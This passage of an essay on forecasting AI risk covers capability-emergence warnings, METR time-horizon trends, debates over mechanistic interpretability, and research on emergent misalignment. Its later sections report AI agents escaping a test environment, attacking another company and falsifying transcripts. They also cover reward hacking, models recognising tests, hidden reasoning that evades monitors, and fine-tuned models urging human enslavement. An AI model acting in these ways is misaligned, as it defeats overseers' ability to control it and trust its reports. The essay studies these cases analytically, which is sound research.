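Researchers can also look for warning signs inside a model while it trains. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) studied the ability to continue a repeated sequence. For example, if "Anna Karenina" appeared earlier in a text and "Anna" appears again, the model should predict "Karenina". In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, this ability depends on components called induction heads. A simpler component, which retrieves information from the previous token, tends to form first.

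Howe trained 30 very small transformers that differed only in their random starting points. They acquired the ability after between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps. The ability typically appeared 975 steps after the simpler component passed a fixed threshold, a warning of about 15% of the training run. Howe calculated a margin of error from half of the models, and every forecast for the other half was correct within that margin. The same rule, fixed in advance, was right for all 10 models of a new design and 9 of 10 models trained on a new artificial language. Watching the loss gave a warning of only about 50 steps, when the ability was already arriving.

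Howe then looked for cases where the rule fails. Howe trained ten models on a language where looking back at the previous token is useful for another reason, and prevented them from acquiring the ability. The simpler component still formed in all ten, so the rule gave a false alarm each time. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required an early sign of the ability itself. Training at half the speed more than doubled the delay between the warning sign and the ability, so Howe replaced the fixed delay with a ratio. Under the new rule, the ability appears after about 1.19 times as many training steps as the warning sign.

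These experiments show that an abrupt change can have a reliable precursor even when the usual measure of progress shows no sign of it. Howe acknowledges that they cover only one simple ability in very small models, and that researchers already knew which component to watch. For most abilities that worry people, nobody knows of a precursor. A leading developer also trains its largest model only once, so it can't calibrate a warning sign on thirty copies.

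### The record of human forecasts

Most forecasts of AI progress come from people who extend a trend and adjust it by judgement. Many of these forecasts can be scored within a year or two, unlike forecasts of extinction.

The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is usually the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In a January update, METR (2026) reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

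Progress turned out to be faster than that trend. In early 2026 the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher revisited forecasts made a month earlier. The long-run trend had implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and the researcher had raised this to 24 hours in case progress was speeding up. In November, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time was now roughly 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled three times in about a year, while the trend had implied slightly less than two doublings. This comparison is rough because METR has changed its set of tasks since early 2026.

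An error in the doubling time compounds. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 11-fold, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 100-fold. The rate can also change for reasons that a trend line doesn't capture. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thinks AI probably drove much of this acceleration at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, but has no decisive evidence. If AI does speed up AI research, AI progress affects its own rate, which is the kind of feedback loop that makes complex systems hard to predict.

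People have also been too quick to treat a failure as permanent. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be the cause. Wei and colleagues report that PaLM, a later and much larger model with the same basic design, did better than guessing. Landgrebe and Smith made a more confident mistake in 2019, when they argued that no machine could ever learn to converse convincingly.

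Forecasters can also overestimate AI progress, depending on what they are forecasting. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of METR's time horizons with the lengths of tasks that AI completes inside two leading companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may arise because the METR figures were extrapolated from another index of AI capability. But real work is also messier than a test with a clear goal and an automatic check, so a trend in test results may not carry over to the workplace.

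METR has begun to study this difference. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. The measurements are least certain for the longest tasks. As of January, METR had timed human experts on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

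So the record supports modest confidence in forecasts of the general trend in AI abilities, but less in forecasts of the details. Anyone who predicted in early 2026 that models would manage much longer software tasks by the end of the year was right, though many would have got the length wrong by a factor of two or more.

### Abilities nobody has named

Every successful method here helps only after someone has thought of an ability and found a way to measure it. Hinted scaling laws require a set of problems and their solutions, Howe's warnings require a known component, and even a simple trend line requires test scores.

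Some new abilities are ones nobody had thought to test for. In 2022, researchers discovered that models could solve harder problems if the prompt led them to write out their reasoning step by step. Wei and colleagues report that this began to help only at around 100 billion parameters, so researchers who tried it on a smaller model would have seen no benefit. Researchers with a large model who never thought to try it would have underestimated what the model could do. Wei and colleagues also write that we probably don't know all the tasks that language models can perform from a prompt. This applied to models that already existed, so undiscovered abilities are a problem for testing as well as for forecasting.

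Broad measures help a little. A forecast that models will complete week-long software tasks covers many tasks that nobody has written down. But it doesn't identify those tasks, and an unexpected ability may have nothing to do with software. Forecasters could also count past surprises, much as biologists use the rate of new discoveries to estimate how many species remain unknown. That might justify expecting some surprises from the next generation of models, but it wouldn't reveal what they will be or how much harm they could do.

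Unforeseen abilities are a bigger problem for some safety guarantees than for risk forecasts, because a forecast doesn't have to name the ability that does the harm. A developer who guarantees that a model can't help anyone make a particular nerve agent can look for that ability using hints, expert solutions and repeated tests. A guarantee that the next model will have no dangerous abilities also covers abilities nobody has thought of, which these methods can't test for.

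## Can a trained network be understood through its parts?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour through its internal components. The hope is that if developers could read a trained network the way programmers read source code, they might find a dangerous ability without first having to think of a test for it. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the aim as specifying a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode, the outline a programmer might sketch before writing a program. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) hoped, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, that such work might even help researchers anticipate safety problems in models not yet built.

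This programme relies on breaking a network into parts, so its results bear directly on premise 3 of the complex systems objection, the claim that nobody can predict emergent behaviour by analysing the parts and combining the findings.

### Neurons, features and circuits

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token it processes, and every layer of the network reads this list and adds to it. Neurons do much of this work. Each neuron computes a single number from the list, its activation, and then adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number. If x is the list, aᵢ(x) the activation of neuron i and wᵢ its fixed vector, the neurons in a layer together change x to

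x + Σᵢ aᵢ(x)wᵢ.

To explain a neuron, researchers have to find out what makes its activation large and what its vector does to the model's output.

Early attempts found neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example comes from an image model, where a single neuron was active for pictures of cats' faces and also for pictures of car fronts. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, called a feature, in the space of activations. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if the three directions are 120 degrees apart. Measuring the activity along each direction gives 1 for the concept that is present and −0.5 for the other two, so the network can tell them apart as long as they rarely occur together. But each neuron is active for at least two concepts,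 so it is hard to interpret on its own.

Sparse autoencoders are a tool for recovering the features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that turns a vector of activations h into a much longer list of numbers fⱼ, most of them zero, and then rebuilds an approximation ĥ from that list. Its training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ |fⱼ|.

The first term penalises lost information, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises using many features at once. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

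A circuit is a set of neurons, features or other components that carry out a task together. The induction heads whose formation Howe forecast are part of one. An earlier component marks each token with the one before it, so "Karenina" is marked "comes after Anna". When "Anna" appears again, the induction head finds the token with that mark and copies it. Elhage and colleagues worked this out in models with at most two layers, while GPT-3, which already existed, had 96.

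### The case against taking networks apart

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think mechanistic interpretability wrongly treats a complex system as a machine that can be understood part by part. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they point out that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking every molecule, and that few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. People also can't fully explain their own decisions. For example, a driver often can't say why they chose one parking space over the one next to it.

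Their main argument is that a leading model's behaviour probably can't be compressed into an explanation short enough for a person to work with. The model's parameters, or weights, fill terabytes, each a billion kilobytes, while a person can work with about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If anyone could compress the model's behaviour that far, they argue, a much smaller model could probably have done the same job. A looser summary is possible, but it would leave out the rare cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and the risks often arise in those cases.

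The argument about size shows that nobody can hold a complete explanation in their head, but people rarely need one. No engineer can remember all the millions of lines of code in a web browser, yet engineers find and fix its faults by looking up the relevant code. The same approach would work for a network only if a small part of it were enough to answer a given question, as in Simon's nearly decomposable systems.

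The argument about rare cases is stronger, and it weakens guarantees much more than forecasts. Suppose a summary correctly predicts what a model will do for 99.9% of requests. That is accurate enough to forecast the model's average performance. But a service that handles ten million requests a day would still produce 10,000 daily responses that the summary failed to predict, and people who wanted to misuse the model would search for such cases.

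Summaries can also lose much of a model's ordinary ability. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when researchers replace a model's activations at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, the model typically predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that this seemed true, though the conversion into computing power is hard to do well.

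Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite a decade of disappointing results:

- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's decision. A 2020 paper found that they barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values.
- In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in the language model BERT. With a different set of sentences, the pattern vanished.
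- In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla used for one task. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and DeepMind gave them a lower priority in March 2025.

The saliency maps are an example of a wider problem. Several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct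 for the number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. An explanation that fails such a test is worthless, but the network may still have parts that a better method could explain.

### Working from whole patterns of activity

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down method, representation engineering, in which researchers instead look for meaning in the activity of many neurons at once. In a simple version, researchers record a model's activations on honest and dishonest statements and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction associated with honesty. They can then measure a new activation along that direction, or add the direction to the model's activations to change what it does. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests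 that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part.

Hendrycks and Hiscott write that analysis at a higher level is "often enough to understand or predict" how complex systems behave. They disagree with mechanistic researchers about which level to study, so a critic who cites them to show that AI is unpredictable leaves out part of their argument. Their approach is a form of coarse-graining, so someone has to show that the chosen patterns still carry the information that matters when circumstances change.

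There is some evidence of that kind for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour. Goodfire built probes that detect reward hacking in real time. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. People can use one without knowing what each neuron does, but it recognises only the kind of behaviour it was trained to find.

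### Can people label the parts?

"Understanding" a network can mean labelling its parts, explaining its behaviour afterwards, or predicting its behaviour in new conditions. Being able to do one of these doesn't guarantee being able to do another. A medical student can name every organ without knowing why a patient fainted, and a doctor who knows why the patient fainted yesterday may not know whether they will faint at high altitude.

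Researchers made much progress on labels in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that ordinary neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. Steinhardt, a co-author, had earlier argued that neural networks are complex adaptive systems.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire went further in October, estimating in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and people don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. The models and tools were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

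Cammarata thinks the field misread its best-known evidence for superposition, and that neurons that seem to have unrelated functions have usually spread from one function into related ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In the image model that had supplied much of the early evidence, almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. After ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, 99–100% were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis, and warns that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations are counted and on what counts as a single function.

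Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). They looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. For example, one neuron is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel author John the Evangelist, and it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent related concepts, so knowledge spread across a network can still be readable.

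A label proves little if people can find an equally good one for a random network, so it matters whether labels predict anything. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another open model. A second model, given only a description, was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that activate the neuron from random text. The researchers also used the descriptions to imitate neurons' strong activations. When they switched a neuron off and substituted the imitation, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

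The same team switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations for each token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. That still leaves 320 neurons per layer, according to a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Reading how a model wrote an answer of 1,000 tokens would therefore mean looking at 320,000 activations in every layer. inneratom-ai also tested 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Hendrycks and Hiscott are therefore right that the explanation grows with the model. AI agents can read far more labels than a person can, but then people have to trust the agents' summary.

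Labels for the parts also leave out how the parts are connected. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that even a perfect set of features would have to share a limited number of channels between layers. As a result, a large weight can connect two features that are never active together in ordinary text. Anyone reading the weights as a program would find many instructions that do nothing or do slight harm. Their model has only one layer, which suggests that researchers are far from reading a large one.

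Researchers can therefore label most of the neurons in some open models, which many of them had thought impossible a few years earlier. If they had failed, forecasters would have lost little, because scaling laws and time horizons can be measured without knowing what any neuron does. Developers would have lost more, because the labels give them evidence besides a model's outward behaviour, which can mislead them if the model recognises tests.

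### Explaining behaviour afterwards

The teams with the most experience of this work have moved away from seeking complete explanations. Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them, but over the past year had shifted towards research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a similar change at Google DeepMind.

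Hendrycks and Hiscott did recommend something like this. But the change isn't strong evidence that complete explanation is impossible, since a laboratory may postpone a feasible project to work on urgent problems. Lindsey describes several such problems. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people need to know why. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only their text may miss more.

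Anthropic now puts much of its effort into translating activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One turns a vector of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. The method works like a sparse autoencoder, except that the compressed form is ordinary language. Training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a description can contain false sentences if they don't hurt the reconstruction.

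Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so. This partly answers Arvan, who argued that we can learn little from a model's behaviour in tests because the model may detect that it is being tested. If developers can see when a model treats a situation as a test, they can give less weight to its good behaviour there.

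Explanations of this kind aren't yet routine. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The investigators found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated. They had no access to the main model, and their report doesn't mention its activations.

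Researchers can explain some behaviour after it happens, one case at a time and with considerable effort. When they can't explain an incident, forecasters find it harder to learn from it. An AI system that attacks a company might have a lasting goal that will cause more attacks, or it might have made an error that it will never repeat. These two possibilities should change a risk forecast by very different amounts.

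More practically, developers without an explanation can't tell whether a repair has removed the cause of a problem. Hendrycks and Hiscott list "unlearning", which is meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, among the successes of representation engineering. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that had undergone various kinds of unlearning for cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining individual neurons helped show how. If the same is true of the methods Hendrycks and Hiscott had in mind, a developer who checked only the model's answers would wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

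### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

Safety depends most on predicting what a model will do, and there is little evidence that this can be done from a network's parts. Tigges and colleagues can predict whether a neuron will be active in a new passage, which is more than labeling the neuron requires. But knowing that the "John" neuron is active isn't enough to predict whether a model will obey an instruction to shut down. Researchers would have to work out the combined effects of a great many neurons, in circumstances where nobody has observed the model.

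Researchers have come closest to understanding a trained network through its parts when looking for behaviour that was planted in it. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of altered models with those of the originals, and built methods that find the hidden behaviour from the weights. Their test cases included emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow flawed task produces broad harmful behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents with access to written descriptions of activations did better than other agents at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These are successes for decomposition, because an auditor can discover what a model would do without first finding the prompt that triggers it. But a fault that arises during ordinary training might leave a less obvious trace, and there may be no unaltered model for comparison.

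A clean result is therefore weaker evidence than an alarming one. Nanda, quoted in *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026), is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, but says that "failure to do so tells us little". The strength of the evidence from a clean result depends on how often the tools miss. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden harmful goal. Her tools find such a goal 60% of the time when it exists, and raise a false alarm 5% of the time when it doesn't. An alarm should raise her estimate to about 57%, while a clean result should lower it only to about 4.5%. For a clean result to lower it below 0.1%, her tools would have to find more than 99% of such goals. Nobody knows how often the tools find harmful goals that researchers didn't plant.

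Lindsey says that Anthropic already builds monitors for its deployed models using tools that translate activations into text, but that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can still strengthen a safety assurance that also rests on tests and other safeguards, if they catch some failures that those miss.

If researchers never learn to predict a network's behaviour from its parts, nobody will be able to guarantee a model's safety by inspecting its weights. Developers would have to base any guarantee on something else, such as strict limits on what the model can do. Forecasts that extend a trend in abilities would be unaffected, but forecasts that depend on the goals of future systems would lose a possible source of evidence. Pessimists and optimists about those goals would both have to keep arguing from behaviour and general principles.

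## Emergent misalignment: unpredictable, or only unpredicted?

Shone and Dunlap could look for emergent misalignment in 2026 because they knew it existed, but at the start of 2025 hardly anyone knew that training a model on a narrow, flawed task could make it broadly harmful. The discovery is a good test of the complex systems objection because it surprised researchers, and they have since had almost two years to explain it.

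### An accidental discovery

Jan Betley of the non-profit Truthful AI and colleagues wanted to know whether language models can describe habits they have picked up in training. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how they fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, by training them a little further on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for code and the reply contained a security flaw that it didn't mention. When the researchers asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o to rate the security of its code, it answered 15 out of 100. It also rated its own alignment at only 40, so they began asking it questions unrelated to code.

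The model said that AI should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a set of eight questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set of 48. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues picked the eight because they had produced interesting behaviour, but chose the 48 in advance. The lower figure is therefore the fairer estimate.

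The effect varied between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, gave misaligned answers less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless the researchers asked it for code. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, reported in the talk *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers substantially more often than GPT-4o.

Evans also described three control experiments. Models trained on secure code showed no misalignment. Models trained on insecure code almost never showed it if the user had asked for such code and given a reason, such as a class on computer security. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the effect, and the intention it implies seems to be what matters. The third experiment used a "jailbroken" model, which researchers had trained to accept harmful requests. The insecure-code model, by contrast, mostly refused such requests but gave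 malicious answers to innocent questions.

Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Evans, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment* (2025), says the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Judging a result on a list is easier than thinking of it unprompted, so the discovery was probably even harder to predict than the survey suggests.

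### What changed inside the models

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) showed that GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, as well as on insecure code.

They looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder. They gave the original and misaligned models the same 44 questions and ranked 2.1 million features by how much more active each was in the misaligned models. They then strengthened 1,000 of the features that had increased most, one at a time, in the original GPT-4o to see whether its answers became malicious. The feature with the strongest effect, which they call the "toxic persona", responds in ordinary text mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it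 made the misaligned models behave better.

Their explanation is that a model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad code or bad advice, so training on bad code makes the model more likely to act like a villain in other ways, such as saying that humanity should be enslaved. This also fits the control experiment, because someone who supplies insecure code for a class isn't a villain.

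The damage was also easy to repair. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

Other researchers made the effect easier to study. Wang and colleagues describe work by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, who built "model organisms", models deliberately given a fault so that researchers can study it. The team produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. A model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, and 99% of its answers were coherent. In a second study, Soligo and colleagues found a direction for misalignment by the same kind of subtraction that representation engineering uses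 for honesty. Adding this direction to a normal model made it misaligned, and removing it from many misaligned models made them better aligned.

Two papers support the idea that models have a villainous persona before fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter model identical text attributed to a reckless speaker and to a careful one, and recorded how its activations differed. Nadaf then blocked that pattern throughout fine-tuning on bad data. The model gave misaligned answers 0% of the time, compared with 27.7% without the block, and blocking a random pattern of the same size made no difference. But the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it isn't yet a practical remedy. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched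 a million web documents for text related to the features responsible for emergent misalignment in four open models, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that one persona or one direction explains every case. They found that the direction from models trained on bad medical advice closely matched the one from risky financial advice but was almost unrelated to the one from insecure code. When they removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Ordinary models told to act evil also showed a different pattern of bad answers from fine-tuned models. Misalignment may therefore arise in several ways, and fixing one may make another worse.

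### When it happens

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models became misaligned in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others became misaligned in one run. The tiny model organisms had trained on bad advice, which tends to have a stronger effect than insecure code, and this may explain why they became misaligned despite their size.

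Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment appeared late, after the models had learned most of the task. In five of the seven runs where it appeared, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill. Evans's team had described a more gradual process, with a gap between insecure-code and secure-code models visible very early. The two accounts may be compatible, because Evans's team tracked the probability of misaligned answers, while Schreiber and Goldstein looked for a statistically significant difference in the answers themselves. A small difference can grow before it passes such a test. Schaeffer and colleagues made a similar point about sudden jumps in ability.

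Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that reported rates of emergent misalignment also depend on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. Two models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways.

### Forecasting it

When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with only 5% bad examples. Misaligned answers didn't appear until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A developer watching this feature would have had a warning while the model was still passing its tests.

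Li and colleagues made predictions from the model as it was before fine-tuning. They measured how far its activations on a question, q, were from its average activations on the training examples, c, using the distance 1 − cos(q, c), which is zero when the two point the same way. The closer a question was to the training data, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and maliciousness was −0.73. This somewhat overstates how well the method works, because they averaged the results over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer where the correlation was strongest. The method also predicts only which questions will get the worst answers, not whether training will misalign the model.

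*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) addressed that second problem with more than 5,000 questions, each asking whether training a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a particular fault, such as deception or flattery. One score was how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case where the fault increased than to one where it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Leading AI models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked for a forecast, and models that forecast the effects on themselves scored 0.45.

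A more structured method did better. An AI agent read the dataset and rated how strongly it encouraged both the fault in question and bad behaviour in general. A simple formula combined these ratings with how often the fault had increased in earlier experiments and how prone the model already was to it. The method scored 0.80 on models and datasets that weren't used to fit the formula, including models stronger than any that were.

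The forecast probabilities were only moderately informative. The fault increased in about 22% of the test cases, so always forecasting 22% would give a Brier score of about 0.17 (0.22 × 0.78), where lower is better. The structured method scored 0.134. Chen and colleagues measured faults with multiple-choice questions, so it's unclear how well the forecasts carry over to open conversation.

Reading the training data won't always be enough to predict misalignment. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, reports that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same examples can do little in one training set and cause misalignment in another. Inspecting the examples separately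 therefore gives the wrong answer about the whole set. But Clarke and colleagues think a simple statistical model explains this result, so an analyst who considered how the examples interact might still predict it.

### What the surprise counts against

Emergent misalignment is poor evidence that emergent behaviour cannot be analysed. Researchers studied the models' internals, found features that control the behaviour and used one of them to predict misalignment before it showed up in tests. The explanation is incomplete, and Li and colleagues may be right that it varies with the data. But only one of the four meanings of "unpredictable" clearly fits the original discovery, namely that nobody had predicted it.

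That is little comfort to anyone who had already vouched for such a model. A developer in 2024 might have fine-tuned a model on insecure code and then checked its safety in the usual way, by asking for dangerous instructions. The model would have refused most of these requests, and she might have concluded that its only fault was bad code. More tests of the same kind wouldn't have helped her much, because she needed different questions, which she had no particular reason to think of. If 5.9% of answers to those questions are misaligned, 50 answers have about a 95% chance of including at least one misaligned answer.

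The later explanation helps the next developer, who can ask those questions and monitor the toxic persona. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was relatively easy, since they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and could compare the model with an unaltered original. When they ranked features using only the training data, without any questions designed to reveal misalignment, the toxic persona was still among the top 100. An auditor who had never heard of emergent misalignment might therefore have noticed this feature, but would have had to work out that it mattered.

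### Did anyone see it coming?

After the announcement, many people said the result was obvious, but Mowshowitz doubts that most of them had expected it. One commentator had correctly predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably. His prediction was much less specific than what happened, and even he was surprised.

The "Waluigi effect", named after a villainous video-game character, was probably the closest thing to a prediction from general principles. It is the idea that training a model to play a good character also makes it easier to bring out the character's opposite. Evans's team tested a version of this idea by fine-tuning base models, which developers haven't yet trained to be well-behaved assistants. The base models became misaligned too, so emergent misalignment doesn't depend on inverting an assistant's good behaviour. A broader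 idea, that chatbots draw their personalities from characters in their training text, has held up better, but people who held it hadn't worked out that training on bad code would be enough to bring out a villainous character.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose forecast of catastrophe relies heavily on first-principles reasoning, wrote "I wouldn't have called this outcome". He thought it was possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far, because it suggested that a model's good qualities are linked, which might keep AI systems useful for longer before they turn on people. He didn't expect this to last once AI became superintelligent. Alex Turner of Google DeepMind thought it was bad news, because it showed a model generalising in a harmful, unintended way.

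People who forecast danger can count emergent misalignment as confirmation only if their theory made it more likely than rival theories did. Even a result that surprised everyone can count, for instance if it had a 4% chance under the pessimists' theory and 2% under the optimists'. Without such estimates from before the discovery, neither side can show that the result supports its theory.

The details also fit poorly with the catastrophe that Yudkowsky and Soares predict. They expect a superintelligence to pursue a stable goal skilfully, whereas these models usually answered normally and occasionally gave exaggeratedly villainous answers. Still, the result makes it harder to argue that developers can rely on a model to learn only what they mean to teach it. A forecast that training would sometimes have unexpected harmful side effects was right, but it was too broad to help predict how harmful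 the next side effect will be.

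## Can an AI system be proved safe without predicting all its behaviour?

Tests can miss faults that nobody has imagined, as emergent misalignment showed, but a proof can sometimes rule them out. Euclid didn't have to examine every number to prove that there is no largest prime, and a programmer can sometimes prove that a program will never do a certain thing, whatever its input. Several researchers argue that nobody can do this for advanced AI. Many of their arguments draw on the theory of what computers can and can't decide, especially a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

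### What Rice's theorem rules out

By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. One such property is never printing a certain password. The theorem applies to what a program does, not how its code is written.

The proof uses Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose somebody had a checker that could always determine whether a program would ever print the password. To find out whether program P stops on input i, they could write a second program that runs P on i with its output hidden, then prints the password. The second program prints the password if P stops on i, and never prints it otherwise, so the checker could determine whether any program stops. That contradicts Turing's result,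 so the checker can't exist.

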